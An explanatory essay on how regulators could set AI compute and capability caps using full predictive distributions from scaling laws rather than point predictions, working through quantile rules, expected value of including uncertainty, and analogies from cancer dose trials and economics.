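# Point predictions and full predictive distributions in setting AI capability thresholds

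## What a threshold decision has to predict

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a duty or a ban applies. Both rest on a forecast of what models of a given size will be able to do. The forecast can be a point prediction, which is a single number with no statement of its uncertainty, or a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible outcomes. The choice between them can change where a rule-maker sets the limit.

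Setting a capability threshold requires a forecast because the threshold has to be in place before the models it covers can be tested. A rule that a regulator writes this year will apply to models that nobody has trained yet, and a developer planning a large training run must arrange security and safeguards before the run produces anything to test. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that when the possible harm is severe, waiting to observe it before deciding how to prevent it is too dangerous, so preparation has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it.

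### From compute to harm

People ultimately want to limit harm, and a risk threshold does this directly by stating what likelihood and severity of harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely, so developers and regulators use quantities they can measure instead.

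Capability is a closer substitute for harm than training compute is. Shah and colleagues place a capability threshold at the level where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. But training compute has a practical advantage, which Heim and Koessler (2024) stress in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas a capability test needs a model to run on.

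Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk, because three imperfect correlations connect the two. More compute generally lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it trains on. Lower training loss tends to go with greater capability, though larger models have done worse on some tasks, and performance on others has appeared to jump. Greater capability tends to bring more risk, but how much depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society can defend itself.

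Anyone who wants to derive a compute limit from an acceptable level of harm must work backwards through this chain. Koessler and colleagues describe part of the process: decide how much risk is acceptable, map the pathways by which a model could contribute to harm, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level. The remaining step is to find the training compute at which that capability appears. An error at any step carries over into the final number. Partly for this reason, both papers recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny (the European Union's AI Act has such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP), and using capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. An outright cap on training runs relies on compute more than they recommend, but it is the simplest case for studying the forecasting problem because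 a wrong forecast has an obvious downside in either direction.

### The scaling law

Only the link from compute to training loss has a well-tested equation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final training losses with the formula

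L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the training loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. E is the loss that an ideal model of the text would still have. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training on a limited sample of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a compute budget fixes the product of N and D but not the split between them.

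A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training loss or task performance to compute, model size or data. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), the version above is arguably still the most popular.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and re-estimated the formula's constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With these constants, the formula predicts a training loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.86 for a run of 10^27 FLOP with the same twenty tokens per parameter. A 1,700-fold increase in compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by only about 6%. A predicted loss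 of 1.86 is not enough to tell whether a model could break into a power company's network, so the later steps in the prediction need their own evidence.

Even the link between training compute and capability is weaker than a compute threshold implies. A threshold based only on FLOP would not distinguish Chinchilla from Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget. Gopher was four times larger and was trained on about a quarter as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla performed better on a wide range of tasks, with a gain of more than 7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

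Effective compute is meant to account for better methods. It is the training compute that a fixed earlier method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method uses 10^26 FLOP to reach a result that would take the old method 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the new run's effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure depends on how performance is measured, because a new method may reduce the compute needed by a factor of four for a given training loss and by a different factor for a given score on a coding test. The developer can measure performance only once the model exists and has to forecast it before then, so effective compute loses much of what made compute attractive for setting limits in advance. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute for the time being and thought it better suited to companies' internal use.

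### Point predictions and distributions

The figure of 1.86 is a point prediction, calculated by putting the best-fitting constants into the formula. A predictive distribution would assign probabilities to 1.80, 1.86, 1.90 and every other possible value, allowing for uncertainty about the constants and the formula itself. The plug-in rule means deciding as if the point prediction were certain to be true.

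Two forecasts can have the same central estimate but very different spreads. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data points from the published figure and obtained an interval of about 0.045, more than forty times as wide. The central estimate stayed near 0.50. Such a correction gives someone who follows the plug-in rule no reason to change anything, even though it greatly changes the estimated chance of a large error.

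To turn a forecast into a decision, a rule-maker also needs a loss function, which specifies how bad each combination of decision and outcome is. (This is unrelated to training loss.) A compute limit above the level at which danger begins may allow developers to lawfully train a dangerous model, while a limit far below that level makes them forgo useful models that would have done no harm. A loss function weights these errors, perhaps counting a limit that is an order of magnitude too high as ten times worse than one that is an order of magnitude too low. The weights cannot be derived from forecasts. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between harms and benefits, and the allowance for the cost of safeguards, as normative questions that companies or, more legitimately, regulators have to settle.

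### Three sources of uncertainty

Some of the spread in a forecast is random variation between models. Two runs with the same N and D will not reach exactly the same training loss, because they start from different random weights and may process the data in a different order. Developers can estimate this variation by repeating small runs with different random seeds, which is one of the checks that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes. The variation would remain even if developers knew the true curve exactly.

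The constants in the scaling law are a further source of doubt. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the standard errors are 0.03 on E and 0.02 on each exponent, and the standard error on B is more than half of B itself. More training runs shrink these errors, roughly with the square root of the number of runs, but the errors matter more the further a forecast extends beyond the data. An error of 0.02 in α changes the penalty for limited size by about 5% when N grows tenfold beyond the fitted range, and by about 15% when it grows a thousandfold. The errors are also correlated, since a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the same points as a lower floor with a gentler one. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic example in which two sets of constants both fit the data to within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the training range, the two fits differ 75-fold in the compute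 they imply for a given training loss. They conclude that a forecast at larger scale should take account of the whole family of near-best fits. Their method produces a range but not a predictive distribution, because it assigns no probabilities to the fits within that range.

The formula may be wrong. In some rival versions, the penalties for size and data interact instead of adding up, and curves that agree over the observed range can diverge beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to inexpensive runs and used them to predict 112 expensive ones. Its own formula had an average error of 0.6%, and the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues had an error 3.9 times as large. This is only one dataset, and the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the winning formula, so it does not establish which curve is right. It does show that the choice of curve matters at a scale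 where the forecast is supposed to be useful. A change in the training method or data can also alter the curve, and small runs made before the change can't be used to predict that.

A predictive distribution has to include all three sources. Published error bands often leave some out. For example, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* treats both the floor and the shape of the curve as known when it draws the band around its own example.

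### An illustrative case

Suppose a regulator is worried about one dangerous capability and wants to cap the size of training runs. Let T, the dangerous level, be the base-10 logarithm of the training compute at which the capability appears, with training methods held fixed. Let c, the cap, be the base-10 logarithm of the largest training compute the rule allows. The regulator does not know T but believes it follows a normal distribution with mean 27 and standard deviation 0.7. These numbers are invented for illustration.

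One standard deviation is a factor of five in compute. The 5% quantile of T, the value with 5% of the probability below it, is 25.85, and the 95% quantile is 28.15. In FLOP, the central 90% of the distribution therefore runs from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^28, a 200-fold range. The range is wide because the distribution has to cover both the uncertainty in the link from training loss to capability and all the ways the scaling law could fail.

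Under the plug-in rule, the regulator treats the mean as the true value of T and sets c = 27, which permits runs of up to 10^27 FLOP. This would be an excellent rule if T were 27, because it would forbid no harmless run. But half of the probability lies below 27, so even if the forecast is unbiased, there is a 50% chance that the danger begins below the cap and the rule permits runs that reach it.

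The "best estimate" is also somewhat ambiguous, since it could mean either the median or the mean of the dangerous amount of compute. The median is 10^27 FLOP. The mean is about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, because the distribution has a long upper tail on a linear scale. Setting the cap at the mean instead of the median raises the chance that danger begins below it from 50% to 79%.

Danger will probably begin more gradually than the example suggests. Shah and colleagues found few cases in which a single step in scale took a model from chance performance on a task to more than 90% success, so T has a definite value only if somebody chooses a success rate that counts as having the capability. The capability also has to be defined precisely. Shah and colleagues mention a threshold for helping an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the ability to cause harm, and note that defining "meaningfully"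 takes a lot of work.

### Drawing the line and judging a model

The regulator here must set the cap before the models it covers exist, so the evidence comes from extrapolation. Choosing how high to set the cap amounts to choosing how large a safety margin to leave between the level that triggers action and the level believed dangerous. Less predictable progress calls for wider margins, as Shah and colleagues note, and if progress is unpredictable enough, adequate protection becomes too expensive to provide.

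Once a developer has trained a model, it must decide whether that model has crossed the threshold. The unknown is now the ability of one existing system, the evidence is mainly test results, and the options are to release the model, restrict it or stop. Nobody can ethically run the real test of whether an amateur could build a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the procedure. A low score may also reflect too little effort by the evaluators. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. Even so, people are just as tempted here to rely on a point prediction, by treating a test score as the model's true ability.

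The forecast made in advance is still a useful starting point at this stage. In the illustrative case, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has about an 8% chance of having the dangerous capability before anyone tests it, and the test results then raise or lower that figure.

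## Computing a limit from a point and from a distribution

To derive a cap from the whole distribution, the regulator has to assign a loss to each kind of error. Suppose the loss is *a* for every order of magnitude by which the cap exceeds the dangerous level *T*, and *b* for every order of magnitude of harmless training that a cap below *T* forbids. With a cap of 27, the loss is *a* if *T* turns out to be 26, 2*b* if it is 29, and zero if it is 27.

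Let (x)+ stand for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise. The loss is then a(c − T)+ + b(T − c)+, of which only one term can be above zero at a time. The regulator doesn't know T, so it averages the loss over all possible values of T, weighted by their probabilities, and looks for the cap that makes this average as small as possible:

expected loss = a E[(c − T)+] + b E[(T − c)+]

E stands for the probability-weighted average.

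### The quantile rule

The best cap follows from asking what happens when the regulator raises the cap by a very small amount d. Let F(c) be the probability that T lies below c. If danger begins below the cap, the increase makes the overshoot worse and adds ad to the loss. This has probability F(c). Otherwise the increase frees some harmless training and saves bd, with probability 1 − F(c). The average change in the loss is therefore

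[a F(c) − b (1 − F(c))] d

When the bracket is negative, raising the cap helps. When it is positive, lowering the cap helps. At the best cap it is zero, which gives

F(c) = b / (a + b)

The bracket climbs from −b to a as the cap rises, so it passes through zero only once, and that point is the minimum.

The best cap is thus a quantile of the distribution, and the two costs determine which one. A newsagent deciding how many papers to order solves the same problem, weighing unsold copies against missed sales. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, credits this result to textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967), and uses the term "Bayes rule" for any decision that minimises expected loss under the forecaster's distribution.

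Under the plug-in rule, a and b do not affect the cap. A regulator that is certain that T is 27 expects to make neither error with a cap of 27, so it chooses 27 whether overshooting is twice as bad as stopping short or a thousand times as bad.

### Working the example

Let overshooting be nineteen times as costly as stopping short, so that a = 19b. This ratio is as illustrative as the distribution itself. The rule then gives F(c) = 1/20, and the best cap is the 5% quantile of T. For a normal distribution this lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

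c = 27 − 1.645 × 0.7 = 25.85

In FLOP, the cap is about 7 × 10^25, one-fourteenth of the plug-in cap.

The expected loss takes a little more work. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.7, the average overshoot is

E[(c − T)+] = 0.7 × [φ(z) + z F(c)]

Here z is the distance of the cap from the mean in standard deviations, and φ is the bell curve's height at that point. At the 5% quantile, z is −1.645 and φ(z) is 0.1031, so the average overshoot is 0.7 × (0.1031 − 0.0822) = 0.0146 orders of magnitude. The average shortfall is larger by the distance from the cap to the mean, 1.151, so it is 1.166. The expected loss is 19b × 0.0146 + b × 1.166, or 1.44b.

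At the plug-in cap of 27, z is zero and φ(z) is 0.3989. The average overshoot and the average shortfall are both 0.7 × 0.3989 = 0.279. The expected loss is therefore (19b + b) × 0.279, or 5.59b, almost four times the expected loss at the cap computed from the full distribution.

| Cap c | Largest run (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below the cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10^25 | 0.2% | 2.01b |
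| 25.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.6% | 1.58b |
| 25.85 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 5% | 1.44b |
| 26 | 10^26 | 7.7% | 1.48b |
| 26.5 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 24% | 2.45b |
| 27 | 10^27 | 50% | 5.59b |

The loss changes slowly near the best cap but rises steeply further above it. A regulator that wanted a round number could choose 10^26 FLOP and add only 0.04b to the loss. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, which is too cautious by 0.85 of an order of magnitude, adds 0.57b, while a cap that is too permissive by 1.15 orders of magnitude adds more than 4b.

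Most of the loss at the best cap comes from setting it too low. The regulator expects to forbid more than an order of magnitude of harmless training, and accepts this because setting the cap too high would cause a much larger loss. There is a 95% chance that the cap will turn out to be too low, but that would not show that the regulator chose badly.

The cap depends on the ratio a/b, which measures how much worse overshooting is than stopping short. With a = 9b the rule picks the 10% quantile, 26.10, and with a = 99b it picks the 1% quantile, 25.37, so an elevenfold change in the ratio moves the cap by only about three-quarters of an order of magnitude. One can also infer the ratio from a cap. A regulator that accepts the distribution and chooses a cap of 26 is acting as if overshooting were about twelve times as bad as stopping short, and one that chooses 27 is acting as if the two were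 equally bad. A regulator should defend a cap only if it would also defend the implied ratio in public.

Someone still has to estimate the costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should start from an estimate of expected harm that accounts for how a model could cause harm and the conditions under which its developer releases it. Expected harm is an average over outcomes, so it can't be calculated from a point prediction of capability alone. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological weapons, the data are scarcer, and one key input, expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack, is missing. For some dangers, then, nobody yet has a good estimate of the quantity set to 19 in the example.

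### A point forecast as a decision

The regulator that uses the whole distribution also ends up with a single number, since a law has to state a limit, but derives it differently. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a paper on forecasting consumer sales, treats the full predictive distribution as the forecast and the choice of any single figure from it as a decision that depends on a loss function. The mean is the best figure if the loss grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the size of the error, and another quantile if errors in one direction are worse.

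Gneiting shows that an uninformed forecaster can score better than an informed one when nobody specifies the loss. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several forecasters. One knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. Another used no information and always forecast 0.05, yet its average absolute error was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and for this skewed process the median was less than half the mean. A forecaster who also knew the process but reported the median had an error of 0.86.

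The same confusion can arise when a regulator asks technical staff for their "best estimate" of the dangerous level. An expert has to choose between the median and the mean, and may also lean towards a low figure because a high one seems irresponsible. If the regulator then subtracts a safety margin, it may be adding caution to a figure that is already cautious. The regulator can avoid this by asking for the distribution or a named quantile.

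Another practical advantage of a named quantile over a mean is that the regulator gets the same cap whether it works in FLOP or in orders of magnitude. Gneiting notes that quantiles carry over under any increasing change of scale, so the 5% quantile of the dangerous compute is 10 raised to the 5% quantile of T. The cap also stays the same if both costs grow in proportion to FLOP, as long as their ratio stays at 19. The mean depends on the scale, so the mean of T and the mean of the compute lead to different caps.

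### The same rule in cancer trials

Doctors already use the quantile rule to set drug doses when they don't know the safe level. In the first human trials of a cancer drug, they look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients suffers a serious side effect. Higher doses should work better but are more toxic. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, describe a method that keeps a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose, updates it after each patient, and sets the next patient's dose at a fixed percentile of the distribution.

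If the percentile is α, the method treats an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. This is the quantile rule with the losses written the other way round. The original design used 25%, which makes an overdose three times as bad. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* also uses a 25% limit on the estimated probability of excess toxicity, in an example with the lung cancer drug ceritinib. At the 25% quantile, the cap in the running example would be 26.53, or about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the cap given by a ratio of 19.

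Some trials start with a low percentile and raise it towards 50% as results come in. The dose would tend to rise even with a fixed percentile, because a low quantile moves closer to the centre as the distribution narrows. Raising the percentile as well means giving overdoses less weight, relative to underdoses, than at the start. Doctors do this because they want to identify the tolerated dose by the end, and with a fixed low percentile their final estimate may be much higher than any dose they have tried. But a preset schedule can recommend a higher dose immediately after a patient has had a toxic reaction. Wheeler and colleagues avoid this by raising the percentile only after a patient has had no serious side effect. A regulator that planned to relax a compute cap on fixed dates would face a similar problem if a new model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

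### When any overshoot is equally bad

The loss function used so far makes an overshoot of two orders of magnitude twice as bad as an overshoot of one. Some harms may not scale this way. If the dangerous capability leads to one catastrophe, the damage may be much the same however far past the threshold the model is.

Suppose instead that a cap above T costs a fixed amount H, however large the overshoot, and that every order of magnitude of permitted compute brings a gain v. The gain continues above T, because a dangerous model may still be useful. The regulator now maximises

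v c − H F(c)

Raising the cap by a small amount d gains vd. It also adds H f(c)d to the expected harm, where f(c) is the density of T at the cap, meaning the probability per order of magnitude at that point. The two balance when

v = H f(c)

This condition depends on how much probability lies right at the cap, whereas the quantile rule depends on how much lies below it.

With H = 10v, one overshoot is as bad as giving up ten orders of magnitude of compute. The regulator needs a cap at which the density is 0.1. The density of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.7 is φ(z)/0.7, so φ(z) must be 0.07, which happens 1.866 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The lower solution is 27 − 1.866 × 0.7 = 25.69, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The chance that danger begins below this cap is 3.1%.

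The other solution, 28.31, is worse than any cap near it. The chance of an overshoot there is 97%, so raising the cap further adds little to the expected harm while still bringing gains. Unlike with the earlier loss function, the best choice may therefore lie at the end of the available range. If the regulator can choose any cap from 25 to 30, it has to compare 25.69 with both ends. Measured against a cap of 25 with no chance of harm, the net values are −0.02v at 25, +0.38v at 25.69, −3.0v at the plug-in cap of 27, and −5.0v at 30, so 25.69 is the best cap.

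The best cap depends on H. When H falls below about 4.3v, the best cap jumps from 26.1 to 30, because the top of the range then gives a higher value. In this example, a cap of 30 is effectively no cap. Two regulators who share a forecast and differ only slightly about the size of the harm could therefore choose opposite policies. Above that point, the best cap changes gradually. Raising H tenfold, from 10v to 100v, lowers it from 25.7 to 25.0, although for caps this low the answer depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a forecast is hardest to check. Under the plug-in rule, the cap is 27 for both values of H.

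Economists study a similar problem in managing natural resources. In *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), a decision-maker draws down a reserve that has a tipping point at an unknown level, and weighs present consumption against the risk of reaching it. The decision-maker learns more about where that point is only when the reserve falls to a new low. For training compute, the equivalent of a new low is a run larger than any before it. Such a run can narrow down where danger begins but also risks reaching it. A cap calculated once, as here, leaves out the value of the information from such runs.

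### What it is worth to include uncertainty

The standard measure of the gap between the two caps is the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU), which is the expected gain from deciding with the whole distribution instead of the plug-in rule. Max Henrion, a decision analyst, introduced it in his 1982 doctoral thesis. His *Catching a plane example and EVIU* explains it with the choice of when to leave home for an airport. The traveller needs 80 minutes if every stage of the journey takes its median time, but allowing only 80 minutes gives about a 50% chance of missing the plane. Missing it is far worse than waiting at the gate, so the best plan is to allow about 110 minutes. The EVIU is the difference in expected loss between the two plans.

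For the cap, it is the expected loss at 27 minus the expected loss at 25.85:

EVIU = 5.59b − 1.44b = 4.14b (before rounding, 5.585b − 1.444b)

Computing the limit from the full distribution instead of a point prediction would benefit the regulator about as much as being able to permit another four orders of magnitude of harmless training. Under the fixed-harm loss, the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is 3.4v.

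The size of the EVIU depends on which point prediction the plug-in rule uses. Henrion fixes each uncertain quantity at its median, and Analytica's *Expected value of information*, a guide to decision-modelling software, also usually uses the median. In the example, the median and the mean of T are both 27. But a regulator that used the mean of the compute itself, 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, would set the cap at 27.56 and have an expected loss of 12.4b. Its EVIU would be about 11b, more than two and a half times the EVIU from using the median of the same distribution.

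The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the true value before deciding, measured here against the best decision under uncertainty. A regulator that knew T would set the cap at T and lose nothing, so the EVPI equals the expected loss of that best decision, 1.44b.

The two measures add up to the plug-in rule's expected loss of 5.59b. About 74% of it (4.14b) comes from ignoring the uncertainty, which the regulator can avoid by doing a different calculation with the forecast it already has. The other 26% (1.44b) comes from the uncertainty itself, and only better evidence can reduce it. In this example, changing the calculation reduces the expected loss by almost three times as much as then getting a perfect forecast would.

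The EVIU is an average over the regulator's distribution, so it can be badly wrong if that distribution is. Similarly, Morgan and Henrion (2012) write in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* that decision analysis in general helps to the extent that people can express the limits of their knowledge as subjective probabilities.

### The value of a test

A regulator can rarely buy perfect information, but it might pay for experiments that narrow the forecast. Suppose it can commission a study that would reduce the standard deviation of T from 0.7 to 0.3. With normally distributed errors, the study would need to measure T with a standard error of about 0.33.

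The expected loss at the best cap is (a + b) × φ(z) multiplied by the standard deviation, so it shrinks in the same proportion as the spread. After the study, it is

20b × 0.1031 × 0.3 = 0.62b

The study is therefore worth 1.44b − 0.62b, or 0.83b (before rounding), and the regulator should commission it if it costs less than that, counting any delay. Most of the gain comes from setting the cap closer to the mean. The cap lies 1.15 orders of magnitude below the mean before the study and 0.49 below the new mean afterwards, whatever the new mean is. If the new mean is 27.5, the cap rises to 27.0, and if it is 26, the cap falls to 25.5. On average the cap rises by two-thirds of an order of magnitude, a factor of 4.5 in compute.

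Someone who follows the plug-in rule would assign this study no value. If T is certainly 27, an accurate study can only confirm it and leave the cap unchanged. The same reasoning applies to every other test of where danger begins, however cheap or informative.

The study would help the plug-in regulator more than the regulator that uses the distribution. If the plug-in regulator moved its cap to the new central estimate after seeing the result, its expected loss would fall from 5.59b to 20b × 0.3989 × 0.3, or 2.39b. This gain of 3.19b is nearly four times the other regulator's gain from the study. Even with the study, though, the plug-in regulator would have a higher expected loss than the other regulator has without it (1.44b).

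Analytica's guide adds the qualification that information often has no value when the result is close to what people expected, because it doesn't change the decision. In the example, every surprise moves the cap a little because the cap can take any value. A regulator limited to round powers of ten would leave the cap unchanged after many results, and would move it only if the study were surprising enough to justify a full step.

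### A measured EVPI

The figures for the cap all come from invented inputs, but medical researchers have estimated an EVPI from real data. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) used records from a large trial of heart attack treatments. They fitted a model to a sample of 1,000 patients to predict the risk of death within 30 days, then estimated how much better doctors' decisions could be if they knew the correct model.

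They supposed that doctors give a more aggressive treatment to any patient with a predicted risk above 2%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise die is 49 times the harm of treating a patient unnecessarily. The arithmetic is the same as for the cap, where a ratio of 19 to 1 implies a 5% chance. They then calculated the net benefit, which is the share of patients whom doctors treat correctly minus 1/49 of the share they treat unnecessarily.

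Treating everyone gave an expected net benefit of 0.0478. The fitted model gave 0.0484, a gain of 0.0006 over treating everyone, and the correct predictions would give 0.0489, a gain of 0.0011. The EVPI is the difference between using the correct predictions and using the fitted model, 0.0005, which is equivalent to correctly treating five more patients in every 10,000 with no additional unnecessary treatment. This is small in absolute terms, but the gain over treating everyone would be 87% larger with the correct predictions than with the fitted model (calculated from unrounded figures).

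This is an EVPI, not an EVIU, because the study compares the fitted model with the correct one and does not measure what doctors would lose by ignoring the uncertainty in their predictions. That loss could well be close to zero, because net benefit is linear in a patient's risk, so a doctor who knows the average predicted risk can choose the right treatment without knowing the spread around it. A large EVPI is therefore no evidence that the plug-in rule loses much net benefit.

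More data reduced the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which fell below 0.00001 when Sadatsafavi and colleagues used data from all 40,830 patients. With samples of 250 patients, the fitted model typically offered no expected gain over treating everyone, although the correct model still offered some.

Their EVPI covers only the uncertainty from fitting the model to a limited sample. It leaves out differences between the trial patients and those whom doctors will treat later, and it assumes that the model has the right form. A similar calculation for a scaling law would cover the uncertainty in its constants but not the chance that the formula stops working at larger scales. It could put the value of further research close to zero just because the developer had completed many small runs, even though the results of larger runs are more uncertain.

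## When the two methods agree and when they part

A regulator can sometimes follow the plug-in rule and lose nothing. Suppose the loss is k(c − T)², the square of the distance between the cap and the dangerous level, so that a cap one order of magnitude too high is exactly as bad as a cap one order of magnitude too low. In the running example, the average over all values of T is

expected loss = k[(c − 27)² + 0.49]

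where 0.49 is the variance of T, the square of its standard deviation. Moving the cap changes only the first term, so the best cap is 27, which is also the plug-in cap. The EVIU is therefore zero. The uncertainty still has a cost, since the expected loss is 0.49k and the regulator would gain that much from learning T, but it has no bearing on where to put the cap.

### Certainty equivalence

Economists call this property certainty equivalence, a term that the notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) credit to Herbert Simon in 1956. The property also holds for some decisions made in sequence. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best plan is the one a planner would choose after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. In the standard version, the loss is quadratic, the state depends linearly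 on the previous state and the action, and random noise is added to the result.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, describes the result in two steps. The decision-maker first works out the best actions as if the future were known, then substitutes the best forecasts. In the lecture's numerical example, a decision-maker tries to keep a quantity near zero while random shocks push it away. The best action is to push back by about 0.52 times the current deviation, whether the shocks have a standard deviation of zero or three. Larger shocks raise the expected loss in proportion to their variance. Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* finds a similar separation between the steps for decision-makers who distrust their own model. The distrust changes the forecasting step but not the first step.

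Even when the loss is quadratic, the two methods can disagree if the action affects the amount of noise. Suppose a regulator wants to use a tax to shrink the largest training runs by one order of magnitude. Each unit of tax shrinks them by an uncertain number of orders of magnitude, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the loss is the squared difference between the actual and intended reductions, a tax of u has an expected loss of (1 − u)² + 0.25u². The plug-in rule uses only the mean effect and gives u = 1, but the best tax is 0.8 because a bigger tax makes the result less predictable.

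### Linear losses and easy decisions

The two methods also agree when the loss from every option is linear in the uncertain quantity. Suppose a regulator has to pay for audits and can choose between a flat fee of $30 million and a price of $2 million per audit. If it expects 12 audits, paying per audit has an expected cost of $24 million and is the better choice, whether the number is certain to be 12 or equally likely to be 4 or 20. The point prediction has to be the mean, because a median would give the wrong expected cost if there were a small chance of very many audits.

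Some decisions are so far from the boundary that no plausible value of the uncertain quantity would change them. Suppose a developer applies to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, and the regulator refuses any run with more than a 5% chance of reaching the dangerous level. In the running example, that chance is about one in 180 million. The regulator would refuse only if the standard deviation of T exceeded 2.4, more than three times the assumed value. A regulator with many such applications can reasonably use a point prediction to decide the easy ones and save the full calculation for runs within two or three orders of magnitude of the best estimate. The shortcut is less safe if the possible harm is so great that even a tiny probability matters.

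### Asking for the right number

A single number can be enough for a harder decision too, as long as it is the feature of the distribution that minimises expected loss. Gneiting proves that a feature is the best decision under a loss function exactly when reporting it minimises a forecaster's expected penalty under that function. If overshooting is nineteen times as bad as stopping short, that feature is the 5% quantile. An expert who knows this ratio can report the quantile, 25.85, and a regulator that treats it as certain will set the same cap as one that has the whole distribution.

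In practice, as *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes, it is rarely evident which feature to ask for. If the regulator asks only for a "best estimate", an expert may report whatever figure would do best under the usual way of scoring forecasts in their field. Applying Gneiting's formulas to the running example gives very different figures for the dangerous amount of compute:

| Measure of forecast error | Best figure to report (FLOP) |
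|---|---|
| Absolute error as a share of the outcome | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| Absolute error | 10^27 |
| Squared error | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Absolute error as a share of the forecast | 1.3 × 10^28 |

All four figures come from the same beliefs, yet the highest is 180 times the lowest. The first measure, absolute percentage error, favours low forecasts because a forecast near zero cannot be off by more than 100%, while a high one can be off by thousands of percent. It is common in business, and between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three of the surveys that Gneiting collects. By coincidence, its figure in this example is very close to the best cap for a cost ratio of 19. With a different ratio or spread, the two figures would be further apart.

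Even the right point prediction has limited uses. If the regulator later decides that overshooting is 99 times as bad as undershooting, it needs the 1% quantile, which it cannot work out from the 5% quantile alone. A developer that weighs the two errors differently also needs a different quantile of the same forecast. The regulator also cannot use the 5% quantile alone to calculate what a further study would be worth, or combine it properly with new evidence.

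Some features of a distribution are also hard to check. Financial firms often measure risk by the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. For T, the average over the lowest 5% of the distribution is 25.56. Gneiting proves that no scoring method gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report such an average truthfully, so a regulator that collected only those averages could not soundly compare the forecasters' records. If the forecasters supplied full distributions, the regulator could still calculate the average itself.

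### Unequal costs

Under the quantile rule, the best cap shifts when costs are unequal, but the plug-in cap does not, and the penalty for ignoring unequal costs has no upper limit. In the running example, raising the cost ratio from 19 to 99 increases the plug-in cap's expected loss from about four to fifteen times the best cap's.

*Certainty equivalence* proves that when the loss is the distance between the decision and the outcome, the plug-in rule using the mean has an expected loss at most three times the lowest possible. The proof holds for any distribution with a finite mean, however skewed. It does not cover the running example, because a loss that counts errors in one direction nineteen times as heavily as errors in the other is not a distance.

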